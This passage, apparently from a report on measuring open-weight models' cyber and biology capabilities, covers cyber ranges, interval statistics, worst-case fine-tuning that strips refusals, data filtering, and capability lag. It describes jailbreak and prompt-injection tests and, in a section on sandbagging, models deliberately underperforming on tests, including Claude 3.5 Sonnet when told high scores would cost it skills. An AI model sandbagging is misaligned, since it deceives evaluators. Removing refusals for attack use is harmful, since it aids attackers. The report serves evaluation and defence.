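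The network in "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and AISI deliberately built a route through the network. Solving it is evidence that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company once it has access, but doesn't show whether the model could get in from outside or avoid being caught. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders for this reason.

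AISI now has a harder range than "The Last Ones", called Zero Energy. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its computers run automatic protection, but no security team investigates alerts, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

### Repeating attempts and reading the failures

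A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time under the same settings, because serving software normally chooses tokens with some randomness. Testers therefore repeat each task. AISI reports the average over all attempts, which estimates how often a single attempt will succeed. Testers can instead count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which indicates whether an attacker with time to retry would eventually succeed. Both figures are useful if the tester labels them.

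After the runs, evaluators have to read the records of failed attempts, because only some failures are evidence about capability. The model may have lacked the skill, refused, lost its connection, run out of tokens or given the right answer in a format that the scoring software rejected. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, lists reliability, scaffold design and test environment configuration among the extra difficulties of testing agents.

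A model can also fail at an unexpected part of the task. Mythos Preview initially failed to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones, so the result could not show how well it would attack them. The newer checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts. Similarly, AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in "The Last Ones" because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

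The tester should decide before the test which kinds of failure justify excluding a run. In Zero Energy, an infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and the model succeeded in the other 11. Excluding the stopped run is fair because the fault had nothing to do with the model. But a tester who looked for faults only in disappointing runs would raise the score without meaning to.

Successful runs also need checking. Lee and Brumley use a program to search every record for signs of cheating or refusals, then read some themselves.

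### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. NIST reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most cyber-capable models did so on 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

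Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3's ten attempts averaged 17 steps and one reached step 32, the other nine averaged about 15. The complete solve was therefore well above its usual performance.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. The institutes switched off the US models' usual system-level safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can access. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, but the figures are for the hosted model.

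The score of 24% for GLM-5.2 differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier, which had a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither publication explains the difference, which could come from different settings or another set of runs. Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on either figure, but an analyst should not treat a change of two or three points on this test as progress.

### How much ten attempts can show

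One solve in ten doesn't mean that Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of success, because a model with a higher or lower chance could easily produce the same result. A 95% exact interval gives the range of chances that are reasonably consistent with it. To find the lower end, the tester asks how small the true chance, p, could be before one or more successes in ten attempts became too unlikely. "Too unlikely" means a probability below 2.5%:

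1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.003

At the upper end, p is so high that one success or fewer would be equally unlikely:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.45

| Result | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, complete solves of "The Last Ones" | 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| A leading closed model, complete solves | 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3, arbitrary code execution | 0 in 41 | 0% to 9% |

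The first two intervals overlap between 26% and 45%. If both models had the same true chance of success and seven solves between them in twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as one and six would occur about 6% of the time, so the solve counts alone are suggestive but not conclusive. The corresponding figure for the models with one and seven solves is about 2%.

The average step reached is more informative than the solve count because it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 30, while both count as failures in the solve count. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps makes it much more likely that the leading models really are better. The ExploitBench results also support this, since a single model with 20 successes in 41 would have an interval of about 33% to 65%, far above Kimi K3's upper limit of 9%.

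More attempts would narrow the intervals. With ten solves in a hundred attempts, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the interval would shrink to about 5% to 18%.

The calculation treats the 41 flaws as a random sample of similar flaws. Lee and Brumley took them all from V8, which Google has hardened against attack, so the 9% limit can't be used to estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed against an old router or a badly written website. The limit also applies only to the model, scaffold and budget that the institutes used.

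Repeating a task is less informative than adding a new one. AISI's set has eight expert tasks, so five attempts at each give 40 results. Suppose a model always solves two of those tasks and never solves the other six. Treating its 10 successes in 40 attempts as independent results would give an interval of 13% to 41%, which is too narrow because the repeated attempts added no information about which tasks the model could solve. Counting two successes in eight tasks gives an interval of 3% to 65%, which better reflects the uncertainty about how the model would do on other expert tasks. Statistical models can separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts, and NIST's *New Report* announces a publication on using such models for benchmark results.

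### Scoring willingness separately

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. A simple score therefore mixes two quantities:

measured success = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those attempted

Suppose model A refuses 40% of tasks and solves half of the rest, while model B attempts every task and solves 35%. Model B looks more capable because model A scores only 30%. But if the tasks that model A refused are about as hard as the others, it could solve 50% of all the tasks once someone removed its refusals.

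In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used different set-ups to test capability and willingness. It turned off the closed US models' system-level safeguards when testing capability, and used the public versions of those models when testing willingness. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters in both cases, as someone hosting the model would.

How often GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on the form of the request. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose and ran for up to 300 messages each. An analyst who tested only the malicious requests could have concluded that GLM-5.2 would not help with attacks.

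CAISI's capability scores may be slightly low because it tested each model only with its trained refusals in place. It also describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model, since they cover only misuse through prompts.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents it was handling for a user. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models. These results are useful to an organisation that wants to deploy the model, but of little use for judging how much the model would help an attacker.

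### Testing biological capability

Testers can't ask a model to carry out a dangerous experiment, so they test parts of the work that an expert could help with. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions.

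By late 2025, the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms than the biology experts' 38%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. AISI also added questions with photographs, for instance of a contaminated dish, and models overtook the experts on those in mid-2025.

To test longer work, AISI asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two grading models score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. AISI had people try some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

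Some studies measure how much a model helps people. AISI found that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in success rate depends on the internet group's rate. If that rate had been 5%, the AI group's would have been about 20%, and if it had been 20%, the AI group's would have been about 54%.

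Someone with a feasible protocol still has to obtain materials and equipment, work cleanly, notice mistakes and repeat steps that fail. Question-answering scores can't measure these practical skills, though good advice may partly make up for a lack of them. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't prove that extra use caused the success, because more determined people may both ask more questions and persist longer at the bench.

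Models were also uneven at computer-based design. They could find genetic sequences in online databases from general instructions but struggled to put the pieces in the right order to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. A high retrieval score would therefore have overstated how much of the whole task they could do.

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 will discuss the subject, but not how useful its answers are.

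### Public results for recent open-weight models

| Model | Cyber capability results | Biology results in the same assessments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capture-the-flag tasks (CAISI); narrow tasks and range (AISI) | Willingness only |
| GLM-5.2 | Capture-the-flag tasks and ExploitBench (CAISI); narrow tasks and range (AISI) | Willingness and detail |
| Kimi K2.6 | ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) | Willingness only, from CAISI |
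| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and range (AISI and CAISI) | None |

Z.ai has published its own cyber scores for GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks the model first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. In separate tests, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED. The Mediafax article doesn't specify which DeepSeek model, so an analyst can't match the score to specific weights.

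There are far fewer results for biology. GPQA-Diamond includes biology questions, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score about 90% on it, so they can clearly answer many questions about the science. But none of these assessments includes a score for writing laboratory protocols or solving problems at the bench, and AISI's biology results cover models released up to October 2025. A biosecurity team that wants to know how much GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would help a novice in the laboratory would have to download the weights and test them itself.

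## Estimating what a modified model could do

An open-weight model's test score depends on the tester's tools, budget and settings. Anyone who downloads the weights can use better tools, allow more attempts, remove refusals or train the model further. The score is therefore a lower bound on what users could get from the model, provided the tester has ruled out cheating and memorised answers. To warn defenders in time, an analyst also has to estimate what the model could do after someone competent has made such changes.

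### More attempts and more time

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it try again. If every attempt were independent, even a weak model would eventually solve most tasks, but a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used a formula that allows for this:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

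Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. An α of 1 means the attempts are independent. Suppose p is 10% and the model gets 50 attempts. With an α of 1, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%, but with an α of 0.5 it is about 52%.

The OpenAI team fitted this formula to results for gpt-oss-120b and estimated that reaching 75% on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges would take 367 attempts per task. An attacker searching source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

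Models also complete more tasks when given more time. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.2's successes on ExploitGym's 869 tasks from 29 to 39, or by about a third. GLM-5.3's successes rose from 105 to 130.

A little human help can also improve a model's results. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. A fully automatic test would have missed whatever those 20 minutes contributed.

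### Unlocking a skill or adding one

Modifying a model can unlock a skill that its weights already contain or teach it a new one. Unlocking usually takes much less data, money and expertise, so an analyst should expect a model modified this way to appear sooner.

The clearest case of a locked skill is one that a model has but refuses to use. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long biology questions because it declined to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing, it almost never refused unsafe requests and scored about as well on general tests as before. Kumari reports that Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

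A gain from further training is harder to classify. One clue is how much training the gain required. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement across a whole subject, the original model must already have contained most of the relevant knowledge. Another clue is whether the original model ever succeeds. A model that solves a task once in 200 attempts has the necessary skill in some form, and training may only make it more reliable. If it never succeeds, the tester can't be sure it lacks the skill, because zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3.6%.

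### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a capable attacker modified it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a model of the same quality from scratch. The team took the attacker's role, using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

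The team made one version of the model that didn't refuse requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training concentrated on web research, expert knowledge and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

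The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, its framework defines High as giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and for the cyber tests it used the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. The team also compared the biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

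The table combines results from the study with human scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical biology knowledge | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
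| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| Long biology questions | Lower | About the same | Above experts (about 20%) |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | No human score |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No human score |

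A "strong expert" here means one at the 80th percentile. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The model card adds that o3 was still ahead in overall reliability and depth.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that these versions generally stayed below o3, and that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. The single point by which gpt-oss beat o3 on one test doesn't weaken that conclusion much. In the model card, which used the release version instead of a near-final checkpoint, o3 scored higher on that test too.

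Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving web research. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss never refused the tasks and the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Browsing produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most of the model's failures were general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a good approach too early. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points.

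### How far the result can be trusted

OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing gpt-oss, and it chose the attacker to simulate, the training and most of the tests. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined to use its stronger best-of-several scaffold in every test because it expected little gain. The review makes a careless mistake less likely, but the reviewers did not repeat the experiment themselves.

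The attempt to reach the worst case was also limited. The training sets were fairly small, the cyber data contained no real examples of previously unknown flaws, and the scaffolds were simple. Wallace and colleagues did not try teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The model card describes the cyber scores as likely lower bounds, so an attacker may be able to achieve more than even the worst-case versions did.

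The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. The team did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so those models' worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores. Skipping that step is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release its own model, but it means the results can't rank all four models by worst-case capability.

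Newer models have overtaken all of the models used for comparison here. In August 2025, none of the models tested could complete even OpenAI's easier cyber ranges without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step range in one of ten attempts, with no special training by the testers. The ranges differ, but an attacker choosing a model in late 2026 would have little reason to start with gpt-oss. "Below o3" still usefully describes gpt-oss in 2025, but it is no longer evidence that open-weight models in general are safe.

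Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at how much each release adds to existing models. If each of ten releases adds two points to the best open-weight score, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the score has risen by 20 points.

No other team appears to have published a replication of the study or a study of similar scope on a 2026 model. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closest because they included a version with weakened refusals, but Kumari doesn't report any attempt to make the model more capable through further training. The best evidence on the effect of such training comes from Z.ai's own work on GLM-5.2.

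### The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, so comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much further training can add to a capable open-weight model. All the figures in this table come from Z.ai's model card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% |
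| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the rise of 7.3 percentage points is equivalent to about 110 more tasks solved. Its standard error is roughly:

√(0.772 × 0.228 ÷ 1,507 + 0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.014

The gain is five standard errors, too large to be chance, but it looks modest because GLM-5.2 already solved most of the tasks. Epoch AI describes the same problem in comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, where tests with scores near the maximum hid a large difference in exploit development. On ExploitGym, post-training more than tripled the number of successes at either time limit, a far bigger effect than letting GLM-5.2 run three times as long.

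CyberGym is also a limited guide to how well a model can find new flaws. According to noze, the benchmark's creators reported 759 program crashes, from which people confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Someone who used GLM-5.3 to search for flaws would still have to check the crashes, or get a model to do it reliably.

These are a developer's claims about its own product, and part of the gain could come from different test settings. NIST reported 24%, which supports the older model's ExploitBench score, but analysts have only indirect evidence for GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

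Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues that GLM-5.3's open weights create risks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This measure is stricter than Z.ai's score, which credits partial progress, so neither figure can directly confirm the other. On 100 tasks from another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four, and GLM-5.2 in none. If the two models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would get all four successes about 6% of the time. The difference is in the direction Z.ai claims, but four successes are too few to show the size of the gain.

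The security company Irregular tested the published GLM-5.3 weights on 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

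Memorisation could inflate CyberGym scores too, because that benchmark also uses known flaws in real software. But GLM-5.2 has the same base model and has presumably memorised much of the same code. Memorisation would therefore explain both models' high scores better than the difference between them, unless the later post-training included more of that code.

Removing refusals can't explain the ExploitBench gain, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It is less clear whether Z.ai added new skills or made existing ones more reliable. The training that Axios described was meant to make the model better at finding flaws, and Z.ai's model card calls the cyber capability "emergent", so the gain in writing exploits may have been partly a side effect.

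The comparison is more worrying for defenders than the gpt-oss study. OpenAI's extra cyber training barely helped a model that struggled with long tasks in general, while Z.ai's training apparently helped a stronger model a great deal. Most criminals lack the staff, data and computing power to repeat Z.ai's work, but they don't need to if the developer publishes the improved weights itself.

### Making dangerous skills hard to restore

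A developer can try to limit what later training restores. Most methods add a defence after the main training run, and these defences usually fail quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers had consistently undone existing defences within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. One explanation is that post-training mostly hides knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so a little more training can recover it.

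O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and for the others they removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. A less strict version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering with both programs took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

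The team tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a second version, in which models couldn't compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

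The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to the paper, that was more than ten times the resistance of the best post-training defences. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those defences, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

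The filtered models could still answer questions about threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, helped prevent this, and the two defences worked better together than either alone. But no combination resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read the same search results directly, so the model might add little in such cases. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many sources or explain them to a novice.

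The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. At a hypothetical $3 per processor-hour, that is about $100, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The experiment shows that filtering beats other defences against a cheap attack, but it doesn't show how much an attacker with a million dollars would have to spend. The models were also much smaller and weaker than GLM-5.2, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out laboratory work.

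OpenAI got less encouraging results from partial filtering. It filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference on biology tests between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result because they tried to remove nearly all of the text, while halving it still leaves plenty for a model to learn from.

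Later work has mostly reinforced the doubts about defences that developers add after pretraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers methods meant to slow harmful training and identifies only two published methods with public models that gave some resistance. The papers on newer methods reported that harmful training could defeat them too. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests six defences on four open-weight chat models, measures them repeatedly as harmful training continues, and concludes that they erode. A developer who stopped such a test early could easily overestimate a defence. Neither paper settles whether filtering would hold up in a model as large as GLM-5.2.

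Filtering also works better for threat-related biology than for hacking. The biology depends partly on specialist facts that a developer can leave out of the training data, but much of the skill needed to write exploits comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Z.ai reported that cyber capability grew unexpectedly fast during general post-training, which suggests that filtering out hacking documents would not have prevented that growth.

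### Models that underperform on tests

A model may also score badly because it is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. A developer could train it to do worse on recognisable tests to avoid regulation, or the model could work out from the prompt that a high score would have consequences. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave several closed models an arithmetic test. Some runs included a document warning that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove the model's arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99% to 34% in those runs. This shows that models can sandbag, but the document made the incentive unusually obvious, so the result doesn't establish that they often do.

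A tester without the weights can disguise the test, change the consequences the model is told about and read any reasoning it writes out. With the weights, the tester can also examine the model's internal activity or, often more reliably, train it on correct answers. A few examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so a large improvement in performance after training on them suggests the model already had the skill. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid skills in models and tried to recover them. Prompting recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the best-hidden programming skill.

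Even with access to the weights, evaluators may miss deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. Some imitated a weaker model so well that their answers did not reveal the sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

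If a small amount of training raises a model's score from 20% to 50%, an attacker could do the same, whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the test format. An analyst estimating what an attacker could achieve therefore doesn't need to know why the score rose. The reason matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model, and a claim that a developer taught it to cheat on tests would need much stronger evidence.

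### Reporting three figures

An analyst can report three scores, because one can't describe both the published model and the modified versions someone might make. This table gives all three for a hypothetical model tested on ExploitBench.

| Figure | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| As released | 30%, with the published weights, a standard scaffold and a limit of 300 turns |
| With stated extra effort | 38%, after two people spent three weeks improving the tools and training the model, using $10,000 of computing |
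| Upper estimate | 41% to 61%, with low confidence, based on the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 |

The first figure is for comparing models under the same conditions. The second is also a measured result, but it means little without details of who did the work, how long it took, and what data and computing they used. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the report should include that. If nobody has tried to improve the model, the entry should read "not measured", because repeating the first figure would imply that extra effort had no effect.

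The upper estimate involves judgement, so the analyst has to show where it came from. Here it uses odds, because simply adding the 30 points that GLM-5.3 gained on ExploitBench could push a strong model's score above 100%. Z.ai's figures imply that post-training multiplied the odds by about 1.6 on CyberGym and 3.7 on ExploitBench. The hypothetical model's odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43, so the larger multiplier gives:

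0.43 × 3.7 ≈ 1.59, and 1.59 ÷ (1 + 1.59) ≈ 61%

The smaller multiplier gives 41%. This is only a rough guide, because an ExploitBench score includes partial progress and isn't strictly a success rate. The range is based on one developer's unverified figures for one pair of models, so a different team might exceed it.

All three figures need dates, and the upper estimate needs revising whenever someone publishes a better version, scaffold or training method. Z.ai announced an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 that was more than twice as high as the one AISI and CAISI had published for GLM-5.2 22 days earlier.

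## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare after a closed model shows a new skill. AISI calls this "preparation time" because people with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

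An analyst calculates the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model on the same test, then counting the days between the two releases. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and did about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

### Months behind and points behind

The analyst needs the difference in scores, not the lag, to tell how much better the best closed model is today. The two measures can change independently.

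The gap in scores between an open model and the best closed model can grow while the open model's lag in time stays the same. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag did not change, because it depends on when closed models first passed Kimi K2.6's score.

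When closed models' scores stop rising, a tiny difference in an open model's score can change the measured lag by months. GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just below GPT-5, which gives a lag of eight months. If it had scored 150.1, it would have passed GPT-5, and the lag would have been measured from a later model. If that model was Gemini 3 Pro, the lag would have been 4.6 months. Epoch's 95% interval for GLM-5.1 is 147.6 to 157.1, so a tenth of a point is too small a difference to measure.

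### What Zero Energy did to the gap

Results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, show how quickly closed models can pull ahead of open ones. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved it.

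The range simulates a research company with separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. The models' only objective was to recover the stored password hash of the research network's main administrator account. An attacker can often use such a hash in place of the password. According to Help Net Security, the range had no planted route, so the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

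GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (95% exact confidence interval for the success rate: 74% to 100%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The router error gave all the models more access than AISI intended, so these results measure what a model can do once it is inside a network. Mathur reported that the next version will test starting positions outside and inside the network separately. The simulated computers also lacked the latest security patches. Neither the router error nor the missing patches explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, because all three faced the same network.

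Suppose a developer had released an open-weight model in December that matched GPT-5.6 Sol on every test. It would have scored 0% on Zero Energy, compared with 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its lag would have been only the time since GPT-5.6 Sol's release. That lag is not a basis for predicting that open-weight models will solve Zero Energy equally soon after closed ones.

The lag for solving Zero Energy runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September until an open-weight model solves it. If none could do so by 1 December, the lag was already about three months. Statisticians call such a measurement censored because only its minimum is known. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects comparable capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, which would make the lag 4 to 16 months.

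AISI has underestimated the pace of progress before. No publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved the much harder Zero Energy, came out five months later. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

### CAISI's ability scale

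AISI compares models on the same set of cyber tasks. CAISI compares them across many benchmarks, using an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate both students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions.

Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

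p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

CAISI reports ability in points, as chess ratings do, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. To get this scale, it has to multiply θ and δ by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174. If A is the model's ability in points and D is the task's difficulty, then:

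odds of success = 10^((A − D) ÷ 400)

An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, which raises a 50% chance to 91%. The Decoder described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability, but that would raise a 50% chance to 500%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

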